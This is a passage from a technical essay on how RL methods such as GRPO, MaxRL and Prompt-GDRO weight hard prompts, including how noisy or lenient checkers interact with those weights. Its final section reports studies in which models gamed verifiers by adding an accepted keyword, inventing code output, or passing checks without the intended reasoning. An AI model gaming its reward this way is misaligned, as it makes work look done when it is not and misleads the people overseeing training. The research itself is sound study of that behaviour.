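In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call these unequal weights a "question-level difficulty bias". Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so every prompt has the same weight and the objective is again the plain average.

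This change can help or hurt a hard prompt, depending on which other prompts it competes with. Under GRPO, a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 has 1.7 times the weight of one at 0.5. Dr. GRPO removes that extra weight, but it also removes the even larger extra weight on prompts at 0.95.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's loss by its length. That division gave short correct responses larger updates and penalised long incorrect ones less. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO prevented incorrect responses from growing steadily longer. The length correction is a more likely cause than the change in prompt weights, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of those weights.

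Some developers instead divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch. That number is the same for every prompt in the batch, so dividing by it does not favour any of them.

### Two meanings of weight

Liu and colleagues say that GRPO gives very hard questions too much weight. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, say that it gives them little weight and favors prompts with middling pass rates. Both claims are right because they use "weight" in different senses.

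Liu and colleagues' claim is about the weight per unit of gain in p, which is h′(p). Heckel and colleagues look at the effective weight, which also accounts for how the gradient of p shrinks when nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. On average, ∇ log π(y) is ∇p/p for right responses and −∇p/(1 − p) for wrong ones. The difference between these averages is ∇p/(p(1 − p)), so ∇p is p(1 − p) times the difference. An update of h′(p)∇p therefore multiplies the difference by h′(p) × p(1 − p), which is the effective weight.

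| Objective | Per unit of gain, at 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9 | Effective weight, at 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| p (REINFORCE, Dr. GRPO) | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.09 / 0.25 / 0.09 |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | 3.3 / 2 / 3.3 | 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.30 |
| log p (rejection sampling) | 10 / 2 / 1.1 | 0.90 / 0.50 / 0.10 |
| Log-odds (GRPO with variance) | 11 / 4 / 11 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

The last row is for a variant that divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. GRPO gives the prompt at 0.1 more weight per unit of gain than the prompt at 0.5, but only 60 per cent as much effective weight. Dr. GRPO gives it 36 per cent as much effective weight.

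The weight per unit of gain shows whether an objective is prioritarian, since it corresponds to the slope of g. A low effective weight can mean only that a prompt is hard to improve. In Nagel's example, the second child has less to gain, but that doesn't mean the child's gains count for less. The effective weight is more useful for predicting where training will make progress. It is only a rough guide, because the difference between right and wrong responses can produce a larger gradient on one prompt than on another.

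Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the effective weights to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with pass rates measured on Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would get 13.9 per cent of the total effective weight under Dr. GRPO and 24.7 per cent under GRPO. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3 and 17.0 per cent.

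### What small groups change

Small groups weaken the priority on hard prompts because often none of the responses is right. With eight responses per prompt, the expected GRPO weights in the running example are 2.3, 1.9 and 2.3 instead of 3.3, 2 and 3.3. The GRPO weight can't exceed about 2.6, however low the pass rate. For rejection sampling, the weights are 5.7, 2.0 and 1.1, and the limit is 8, the number of responses. To target log p exactly, the trainer can keep sampling until it has a fixed number of right responses, but this takes many samples on hard prompts.

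Bay and Yearick calculate how many responses per prompt GRPO needs for its expected update to reach 95 per cent of the large-group value. It needs 11 for a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 and 69 for one with a success rate of 0.05.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) identifies another effect of small groups. Only mixed groups, with both right and wrong responses, produce an update. A mixed group of eight has a mean reward of at least 1/8, even if the true pass rate is 0.01. On hard prompts, the mean in these groups is therefore too high on average, and right responses get too small an advantage. At a pass rate of 0.1, a right response gets an average advantage of 0.79 under Dr. GRPO, compared with 0.9 using the true pass rate. On easy prompts, wrong responses get too small a penalty.

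The bias remains after dividing by the standard deviation. At a pass rate of 0.1, the true GRPO advantage of a correct response is 3.0, but a group of eight responses can give it at most 2.65.

Yang and colleagues note that this bias disappears on average when all groups count, including those that produce no update, so Dr. GRPO does not give hard prompts less weight overall. With groups of eight, its expected update is exactly 7/8 of ∇p at every pass rate, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the common factor. Mixed groups are rarer at a pass rate of 0.1 than at 0.5, but each one has 1.7 times the weight per unit of gain, which exactly compensates. Yang and colleagues' proposal to increase the advantage of right responses to hard prompts is therefore better understood as adding priority than as repairing the average objective.

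### Rewards with partial credit

GRPO's weights correspond to a function h only when responses are graded as right or wrong, because only then does p determine the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose responses to one prompt earn 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, and responses to another earn 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both prompts have an average reward of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5, so GRPO gives them weights of 10 and 2. Both weights would have to equal the slope of h at 0.5, but h can have only one slope there.

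A developer who uses GRPO with rubric scores, or with the share of unit tests passed, gives extra weight to prompts whose responses all score about the same, whether good or bad. Dr. GRPO does not have this problem, and its objective is still the average reward.

### Does the choice of h matter?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the identity, because a sufficiently expressive model reaches the same optimum under every h. They compare the choice to one between log loss and hinge loss, two standard losses for training classifiers that lead to the same boundary when the classes can be separated perfectly. They expect the best h to vary with the context.

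The argument assumes that the model has the capacity to solve every prompt and that training continues until it does.

When a model lacks enough capacity, different choices of h can have different optima. Suppose a model must divide a fixed capacity between a hard prompt and an easy one. The hard prompt's pass rate is 0.4 times its share of the capacity, and the easy prompt's is 0.9 times its share.

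| Objective | Share for the hard prompt | Hard pass rate | Easy pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0% | 0 | 0.90 |
| GRPO | 7% | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| log p | 50% | 0.20 | 0.45 |

More training would not bring these results together. Real models don't divide their capacity this neatly, but their prompts do compete for shared parameters.

Training time matters even if capacity is unlimited. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own parameter, so no prompt could interfere with another. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest had an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Part of this difference may come from step size, since GRPO's updates are at least twice as large at the same learning rate. Both pass rates would approach 1 given enough time, as follows from Davis and Recht's argument.

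Heckel and colleagues use an idealised model to find which weights raise a prompt's pass rate to a target fastest, given a fixed total weight over the course of training. GRPO's weights need the fewest updates. But when the pass rate p is low, the trainer must sample many responses to find a correct one. If the compute per update therefore grows as 1/p, the best weights rise more steeply than GRPO's as p falls. By their formulas, raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 50 units of compute with equal weights, 25 with GRPO's and 18 with the weights that come from maximising log p. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 10.6, 9.9 and 9.7 units respectively, so the choice of weights hardly matters there.

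Their experiments on language models show a similar pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles without supervised fine-tuning first. The model initially solved about 2.5 per cent of the puzzles. GRPO and an equal-weight method both raised this to about 74 per cent, while methods that gave more weight to low pass rates reached about 80 per cent. The two groups performed similarly for the first 150 to 200 steps. GRPO and the equal-weight method then levelled off, while the others kept improving when some prompts still had very low pass rates. Three runs of one of the methods that favoured low pass rates gave similar results.

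The steeper methods also update the model when every response is wrong, which GRPO can't do. When Heckel and colleagues turned off these updates for one method, it did worse but still beat GRPO. The choice of weights made no notable difference on two models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and started at about 30 to 40 per cent accuracy.

Two methods with the same h can also produce different results. Rejection sampling did much worse on the puzzles than another method with the same expected update. The other method also learns from wrong responses, which makes its updates less noisy.

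Tests of GRPO's weights support Davis and Recht's doubt. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the company Mistral, compares dividing by each group's standard deviation, dividing by that of a larger batch, and not dividing at all. It finds no significant difference, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports similar performance for the same three options. The options could still differ on the hardest prompts, but these results give little reason to choose GRPO's h over the identity. A steeper h is easier to justify when a run starts with many prompts at very low pass rates and will end before the model solves them.

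## Raising the weight of hard prompts in reinforcement learning

If a run starts with many prompts at very low pass rates, a developer can give them more weight using any of three methods from 2026. The first changes a divisor in the advantage, the second uses a steeper weight function, and the third lets an adversary set the weights during training. All three have trouble with prompts for which every sampled response is wrong.

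### Dividing by the number of successes

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduces MaxRL, which aims to maximise the average of log p, as rejection sampling does. Suppose the model samples N responses to a prompt and K of them are right. REINFORCE adds up ∇ log π(y) over the right responses and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead, and skips the prompt if K is zero. With 16 samples, a lone right response therefore counts 16 times as much as under REINFORCE, while each of eight right responses counts twice as much.

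The weight this gives each prompt follows in four steps.

1. If at least one response is right, the average of ∇ log π(y) over the right responses has an expected value of ∇p/p. The chance of at least one right response among T samples is 1 − (1 − p)^T. The expected update is therefore ∇p multiplied by the weight (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p.
2. That weight is the sum of a geometric series, 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(T − 1). None of the T terms exceeds 1, so the weight can never exceed T, the number of samples.
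3. The slope of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k − 1). Each term of the series is thus the slope of one pass@k, divided by k. MaxRL therefore maximises pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@T/T.
4. With one sample, only pass@1 remains, which is the average objective. As T grows, the weight approaches 1/p, the slope of log p.

| Samples per prompt | Weight at 0.01 | Weight at 0.1 | Weight at 0.5 | Weight at 0.9 |
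|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 128 | 72 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With 16 samples, a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 gets only 1.8 times the weight of a prompt with a success rate of 0.1, whereas a true logarithm would give it ten times the weight. Taking more samples changes the objective itself, increasing the relative weight of hard prompts. Under REINFORCE, more samples only reduce noise.

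Tajwar and colleagues recommend a version that, unlike rejection sampling, also learns from wrong responses. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by that mean, so every wrong response in a group with at least one success has an advantage of −1. This usually makes the updates less noisy. The method still skips groups with no success, so it loses the last term of the series, and T = 15 with 16 samples.

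### How MaxRL performed

In their largest experiments, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem, and tested both models on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the MaxRL-trained model had a higher pass@k than both the base model and the GRPO-trained model, and its pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate. That saving is available for code with good tests, but not for most open-ended requests.

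When SmolLM2-360M-Instruct was trained on GSM8K, with up to 50 passes through the same problems, MaxRL started more slowly than GRPO and RLOO, an equal-weight method. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about ten passes. MaxRL overtook them only after about thirty, then reached a higher peak. A developer limited to ten passes would have had little reason to choose MaxRL.

MaxRL did best on procedurally generated mazes, where the model never saw the same problem twice. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. The model had only about 3 million parameters, but the result is good evidence that extra samples can't always make up for flat weights.

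The comparison with base models can mislead when the token limit is tight, because base models tend to write longer answers and more of them get cut off. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that this can create or hide the point at which a base model overtakes a trained one. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, two trained 1.5-billion-parameter models fell slightly behind their base models at large k, but the evidence did not support a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. The token limit is less likely to explain MaxRL's advantage over GRPO, because that comparison is between trained models.

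### Choosing a weight function directly

Heckel and colleagues multiply the usual advantage, the reward minus the group's mean, by a function of the prompt's pass rate. They test three "asymmetric" functions, which favour prompts with low pass rates, and a fourth that gives all prompts the same effective weight.

| Method | Weight per unit of gain | At 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
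| Linear-R | 1/p | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Sqrt-R | 1/(p√(1 − p)) | 10.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Plateau-R | 1/(2p(1 − p)) below 0.5, then GRPO's weight | 5.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Uniform-R | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 11.1 | 4.0 | 11.1 |

Only Linear-R is prioritarian over the whole range of pass rates. Sqrt-R's weight starts to rise again at a pass rate of two thirds, and Plateau-R's at one half.

On the arithmetic puzzles described earlier, all three asymmetric methods did better than GRPO, but Uniform-R did not. It gives a prompt at 0.1 as much weight as any of the other methods does, but it gives the same weight to a prompt at 0.9. This suggests that hard prompts need more weight than easy ones, not just a high weight.

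A second run from scratch gave a smaller gain. Llama-3.1-8B started at 1.3 per cent on GSM8K, and Plateau-R finished slightly ahead of GRPO.

After supervised fine-tuning, the choice of weights made no difference for some models, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. By step 90 of that model's training on MATH, a set of competition problems, almost none of the problems had a very low but nonzero pass rate, so there were few problems on which the steeper methods' extra weight could matter.

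Heckel and colleagues' idealised model fits this pattern. Each update raises a prompt's log-odds of success in proportion to its weight w, so the number of updates spent near a pass rate p is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)w). If one update takes c(p) compute and the total weight is fixed, total compute is lowest when w is proportional to the square root of c(p)/(p(1 − p)). This gives GRPO's weights when c(p) is constant and Sqrt-R's when c(p) grows as 1/p.

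The 1/p scaling applies only when the pass rate is well below one divided by the number of samples, which is about 0.06 for 16 samples. Steep weights should therefore help most while many prompts are below that level. The theory models each prompt separately, so it can't predict how much the extra weight would hurt performance on other prompts.

### Letting an adversary choose the weights

Prompt-GDRO, from *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, applies group DRO to groups that it forms during training. It sorts prompts into ten equal-width bins by their recent pass@8. A prompt changes bins only when its average pass@8 crosses a boundary by some margin, so that noise doesn't move prompts back and forth. The method then sets the weights at each training step.

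1. Compute the average training loss of the prompts in each bin.
2. Update a moving average of that loss, which is the bin's score.
3. Exponentiate a multiple of the score to get the bin's weight.
4. Multiply the advantages of every response to a prompt in that bin by the weight, up to a cap.

Using the average loss keeps a bin from gaining weight just because it contains many prompts. The moving average also discounts old losses, so a constant gap in loss between two bins doesn't make the ratio of their weights keep growing, as it would in the original group DRO.

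A companion method, Rollout-GDRO, changes the number of samples instead of the weights. An adversary gives some bins more samples per prompt and others fewer, keeping the average at four. The two methods ran separately, on Qwen3 base models and 14,100 mathematics problems. The table gives pass@8 in per cent, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
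|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 (+9.7%) | 56.1 (+10.6%) |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 (+13.1%) | 62.3 (+10.6%) |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 (+9.0%) | 67.8 (+9.2%) |

The absolute gains are between 4.9 and 7.4 points. Average accuracy rose on all six benchmarks at every model size. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so some of the gain could be luck. Some could also come from larger training steps, because Prompt-GDRO's weights don't have to average 1.

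The gains do not show that prioritising the hardest prompts works, because Prompt-GDRO did not mainly favour them. By the paper's definition, bin 0 holds the prompts with the lowest pass@8, which have pass rates below about 0.013 per attempt, although one caption describes it as holding "solved tasks" and another calls the top bins the hardest. Later in training, the weight concentrated on bins 6 to 8, where pass@8 is between 0.6 and 0.9. That corresponds to a pass rate of about 0.11 to 0.25, so these prompts were hard but within reach. For most of training, the weights favoured bins that were easier than the average prompt's. Only the largest model's weights eventually came to slightly favour harder bins, after most of its prompts had reached the top bins.

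The loss that guides the adversary helps to explain this. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues found in *Multi-Task GRPO* that GRPO's loss is a poor guide to what the model handles worst. Even in a group with both right and wrong responses, the advantages average zero until the model moves away from the version that produced them. A developer who wants the adversary to favour the worst prompts should use average rewards instead.

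### How much priority is enough?

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) extends MaxRL to weights that approach p^(−γ), where γ is the same as ε in Atkinson's family. A γ of 0 gives the ordinary average, 1 gives MaxRL, and larger values give steeper weights. The method multiplies the average gradient over the correct responses by a number that depends on how many were correct. The table shows this multiplier for groups of 16.

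| Right responses | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When γ is above 1, the largest updates come from groups with only one right response, where the evidence is also weakest. Zheng proves that the noise grows with the square of the multiplier. I would not set γ above 1 without many more samples per prompt.

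Zheng also derives how much a short training step of fixed length improves a chosen measure, assuming that prompts don't affect one another. By his formula, the best weights equal the slope of the measure. Equal weights are therefore best for improving the average pass rate, and MaxRL's weights are best for improving the average of log p. Steeper weights can improve the average pass rate more than equal weights do only over a longer run, by bringing prompts to a level where they learn faster. *RL2ML* offers theory rather than training runs, but its result fits MaxRL's slow start on GSM8K.

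*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 1 December 2026) supports giving hard prompts moderate priority. The paper trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on software repairs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs. It compared Dr. GRPO, MaxRL and a weight of 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate on a prompt. The 1 − p weight, which is equivalent to maximising pass@2, favours a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 over one at 0.9 by nine to one, as MaxRL's does in the limit, but it treats prompts at 0.01 and 0.1 almost alike.

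They fitted a curve in which the share of unsolved problems falls as k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts. The base model had b = 0.39, so ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share by a factor of about 2.5. Training with Dr. GRPO lowered b to 0.34 and the factor to 2.2. b was 0.37 after training with MaxRL and 0.39 with the 1 − p weight, so MaxRL's steeper weighting among the hardest prompts brought no visible benefit here. Dr. GRPO produced the largest improvement shared by all prompts, so the plain average was not worse in every respect.

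On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, methods whose effective weight peaked at pass rates between 0.25 and 0.4 had the best pass@100. Decugis and colleagues argue that a fixed focus on harder prompts makes noise a growing share of each update, because the prompts still unsolved late in training are often faulty or too hard for the model.

Their own method, FADE, shifts weight from hard prompts to easy ones as the model improves. It multiplies the usual advantage by (1 − p)^(α − 1), where p is the prompt's pass rate and α is the average failure rate divided by the average pass rate. When the average pass rate is 0.2, the weight is (1 − p)³, which strongly favours hard prompts. At an average of 0.5 the weights are equal, and above that FADE favours easy prompts. At an average of 0.8, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 has about five times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.1.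 FADE also gives wrong responses more weight when the model's outputs become too uniform. It beat the best fixed weights at every k on LiveCodeBench. Shifting weight to easy prompts may be a sensible way to speed up learning, but a developer who gives hard prompts priority for moral reasons would have to set a minimum for α that is greater than 1.

A prompt's weight also affects its own pass rate less than the formulas suggest. In the software experiments, the success rate rose from 0.44 to 0.74 on trained tasks and from 0.44 to 0.77 on tasks outside the training set. If most improvement comes from skills that carry over between tasks, extra weight on one prompt mainly changes which skills the model is trained on.

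Those skills can conflict. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a shift of probability between strategies that many prompts share. It proves that once the strategies have specialised, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. In that model, priority weights can influence which prompts get worse results, but they can't raise pass@1 without making results worse on some prompts.

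### When every sample is wrong

If all the responses to a prompt are wrong, GRPO, MaxRL and Prompt-GDRO give each one an advantage of zero, so giving the prompt more weight has no effect. *I-SDPO* (2026) puts the chance that all 16 samples are wrong at about 18.5 per cent for a pass rate of 0.1 and 2.8 per cent for a pass rate of 0.2. For a pass rate of 0.01, the chance is 85 per cent. Prompt-GDRO used four samples per prompt, so at least 95 per cent of the groups in its hardest bin could be expected to contain no right response.

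If the objective includes a KL penalty, only the penalty acts on such a group. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that this can make the model drift or even unlearn on hard prompts. It also reports that many prompts still earned no reward after a full pass of GRPO training.

Linear-R learns from groups with no right response by giving every response in them an advantage of −1. For all other groups, it computes the same advantages as the recommended version of MaxRL. Making wrong responses less likely raises the pass rate on average, because some of their probability moves to right responses. But the effect is small. With 16 samples and a pass rate of 0.01, groups with no right response are 85 per cent of the total but supply only about 6 per cent of Linear-R's expected update. If the true pass rate is zero, they supply only noise.

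Experiments give conflicting results on whether to keep updates from groups with no success. Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL performed better without them. Heckel and colleagues got worse results without them on the arithmetic puzzles, but on GSM8K, where these groups dominated early training, they switched off the updates from these groups for the first 50 or 100 steps.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, suggest that wrong responses should not all count equally. They tracked prompts that the model had never solved and found that it tended to be less certain near the start of its responses to those it was about to solve. Their method, NAPO, compares uncertainty in the first fifth of each response with uncertainty over the whole. If no response in a group succeeds, the one with the highest ratio gets an advantage of −1, the one with the lowest gets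 0, and the rest fall in between.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with NAPO and with GRPO, then tested both versions on AIME, an annual competition with 30 problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the NAPO version solved 24 of the 2024 problems and the GRPO version solved 21. On the 2025 problems, NAPO solved 16 and GRPO solved 14. NAPO's pass@1 was higher than GRPO's on the 2024 problems (29.9 per cent against 28.3) but lower on the 2025 problems (12.2 against 13.5).

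A version that gave every wrong response in such groups an advantage of −0.1 did far worse, with a pass@1 on the 2024 problems 20 points below NAPO's and close to the untrained model's. Decugis and colleagues offer a possible reason. When a group's advantages add up to less than zero, training raises the probability of tokens the model never sampled, and the widely used Adam optimiser amplifies these small updates. The model then drifts towards unlikely text. This doesn't explain why Heckel and colleagues saw a benefit, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

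NAPO's evidence is also limited. Its gains of two and three problems come from one trained model per method, and results on a Llama model were mixed. *Prompt replay* (2026) also warns that the Qwen2.5-Math family gains accuracy easily, in ways that often don't carry over to other models. The safest default is to skip groups with no success.

### Reweighting, resampling and extra samples

A developer can give a prompt priority by multiplying its advantages, drawing it more often, or sampling more responses each time it comes up. Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 0.05 and the developer wants to double its influence. The table assumes a method with equal weights, such as Dr. GRPO, and code that averages over each prompt's responses. It compares the update and its relative noise with those from the usual group of eight responses.

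| Change | Samples | Expected update | Relative noise | Chance of a right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 1 | 34% |
| Double the weight | 8 | 2 | 1 | 34% |
| Draw the prompt twice | 16 | 2 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Use one group of 16 | 16 | About 1 | About 0.7 | 56% |

Doubling a prompt's weight needs no extra samples, but it doubles the noise along with the update and leaves the chance of finding a right response unchanged. Drawing the prompt twice reduces the noise relative to the update and raises that chance, but it leaves fewer samples for other prompts if the total is fixed. It is also an option when the advantages are hard to change in the training code. Heckel and colleagues describe a scheme from the Kimi team that draws problems in proportion to 1 − p. Combined with GRPO's own weights, this gives a total weight of √((1 − p)/p), which is 3, 1 and 0.33 in the running example.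 When Heckel and colleagues applied that weight directly on the arithmetic puzzles, it did worse than the other asymmetric methods.

Sampling more responses to a prompt mainly makes the update more reliable. It gives the prompt extra weight only if the algorithm or the code ties weight to the number of samples. Under MaxRL, going from 8 to 16 samples raises this prompt's weight from 6.0 to 10.7. Code that averages over all responses in a batch, rather than first over each prompt's responses, also gives more weight to prompts with more samples. A developer who adds both samples and priority weights should check for this, or the prompt may get priority twice.

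Methods that reallocate samples among prompts often aim at something other than favoring the hardest ones. *Prompt replay* reuses prompts that give a strong training signal, which peaks at a pass rate of 0.5. Rollout-GDRO's theory sets the number of samples for each bin of prompts in proportion to the square root of the bin's noise. If the noise follows the variance of right-or-wrong rewards, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 should get about five times as many samples as one with a pass rate of 0.01.

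The choice of method should depend on how often a group of sampled responses to a hard prompt includes at least one right response. If most groups do, reweighting takes the least compute, and MaxRL is a good first choice because it is a small change with broad experimental support. If most groups don't, the developer should sample more responses per prompt before raising any weights. A 90 per cent chance of at least one right response takes about 22 samples at a pass rate of 0.1, 230 at 0.01 and 2,300 at 0.001. At a pass rate of 0.001, teaching the model from worked solutions first will usually take less compute.

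## Telling improvable prompts from faulty or unsolvable ones

A prioritarian objective gives extra weight to gains on the prompts a model handles worst, so a prompt that cannot improve should get no training effort, however large its weight. An example is a question that omits a figure needed to answer it. Such a prompt can still take up a lot of training effort, because the algorithm is guided only by rewards, and a wrong reference answer or a lenient check can reward a response that helps nobody. On a low-scoring prompt, that false reward counts as the most valuable kind of gain.

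### How false rewards collect on hard prompts

Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 2 per cent of wrong ones. If the model's true pass rate is p, its measured pass rate is p + 0.02 × (1 − p), and 0.02 × (1 − p) of all responses are wrong but rewarded. The last column below shows the priority weight under a logarithmic g, computed from the measured pass rate.

| True pass rate | Measured pass rate | Share of rewarded responses that are wrong | Weight |
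|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 100% | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 66% | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.510 | 2% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.902 | 0.2% | 1.1 |

The unsolvable prompt in the first row has the largest weight, and everything the model learns from it is wrong. MaxRL limits the damage somewhat because its weight depends on the number of samples. With 16 samples, it gives the unsolvable prompt a weight of about 13, which is still more than six times that of the prompt at 0.5.

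Suppose half the prompts have a true pass rate of 0.01 and half have 0.5. Wrong responses make up 5.5 per cent of rewarded responses if each counts equally, but 34 per cent of the total weight if the weights are logarithmic. If training makes these wrong responses more common, the measured pass rate rises and the prompt's weight falls, as if the model had learned to solve it.

A wrong reference answer is worse than a lenient check, because it also withholds the reward from right answers. If the model answers an easy prompt correctly 90 per cent of the time and gives the wrong reference answer 2 per cent of the time, the prompt has a measured pass rate of 0.02 and a weight of 50. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a real example, a word problem about the total cost of taking nine pills a day for 14 days. The model correctly answered $574,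 but the reference answer was 41, the cost for one day.

### What noisy rewards do to training

Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter, mainly because they have studied different kinds of error. The most reassuring results come from random noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and randomly reversed the results of the unit tests. With up to 20 per cent noise, the model's score on held-out problems stayed within one percentage point of its score after training without noise, though the uncertainty range at the 20 per cent level ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

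In the main experiment, each reversal applied to all the responses to a prompt at once, which flips the sign of every advantage. At 20 per cent noise, the expected advantage therefore keeps its sign and is 60 per cent of its clean value. If every response fails every test, reversing the results makes them all pass, and the advantages are zero either way. Whole-group reversals never produce a lone false reward on a hard prompt, which is the case that matters for priority weights, but reversing the results of single responses can. At 10 per cent noise, single-response reversals reached a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group reversals and 0.900 for clean training, though the single-response version had only two runs.

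Random noise also changes each time a prompt comes up, whereas a wrong reference answer stays wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied lasting errors like this in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier work had reported good results from training on answers that were supposedly all incorrect. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and found that at least 16 per cent of the "incorrect" answers were right. After they removed these, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest gave 8 to 10 per cent lower accuracy than training on clean data, and about the same accuracy as rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. Several GRPO variants, including Dr. GRPO, did not recover the lost accuracy when half the answers were wrong.

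That result comes from a model family in which odd reward effects are common, as *Prompt replay* warns. Zhu and Kang's second experiment is more convincing. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the human errors they found in 372 of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave 5.7 to 12.1 per cent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

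Lenient checks can do more harm still, because the model can learn to produce the wrong answers they accept. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums of decimal numbers with deliberately flawed checkers. Random errors, and checkers that consistently rejected some right answers, mostly only delayed learning. When the checker also accepted answers that were nearly right, accuracy stopped improving early. By about step 50 almost every wrong answer passed, so the rewards barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models began their responses with it and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but their accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with an accurate checker. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because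 the models learned to write code and invent its output. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found that the number of problems sharing a wrong answer helps to predict whether training will increase cheating, meaning wrong answers that the checker accepts. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, and varied how many problems shared the same one. Before training, about 13 per cent of accepted responses were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5 per cent when each wrong answer was accepted on a single problem, but raised it to 16 per cent on average when all 64 problems accepted the same one. The ten runs with the shared answer varied widely, and half ended below the starting level. When the learning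 rate was three times higher, cheating increased in all ten, by 60 percentage points on average.

This happens because problems share parameters. Training on a problem where a wrong answer is marked correct makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on one where it is marked wrong makes it less likely. Li, Pandey and Chen weighted all problems equally, but priority weights would change how much each problem contributes to the total effect. If a wrong stock answer is marked correct on a tenth of the prompts, and those prompts get ten times the weight of the others, their share of the total weight rises from 10 to 53 per cent. Steep weights could therefore spread an error that training would otherwise have suppressed.

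Models also seem to start cheating when they stop making honest progress. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models began exploiting the checker once their true performance had stopped improving. They had first been fine-tuned on about 15,600 examples, and cheating in 1.2 per cent of these was enough to cause this. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a less blatant form, in which a model satisfies the check while avoiding the reasoning the task was meant to require. For instance, a model asked to infer a general rule from labelled examples can list the label of each one instead.

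Rewarding correct answers can still make a model worse. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* trained models on one problem at a time, which takes priority to its extreme by putting all the weight on one prompt. On one hard geometry problem, the checker rewarded responses that stated the right answer with no reasoning. After 58 steps, the average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems had fallen from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent. Training on other hard problems improved the model, so difficulty alone did not determine the outcome. But three models trained only on problems they had failed in all eight attempts had average scores 1.1 to 11.2 points lower than when trained on all the problems.

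None of these experiments varied the priority weights, so only the arithmetic above supports the claim that steep weights make noise worse. I find the arithmetic convincing for persistent errors, but random errors worry me much less.

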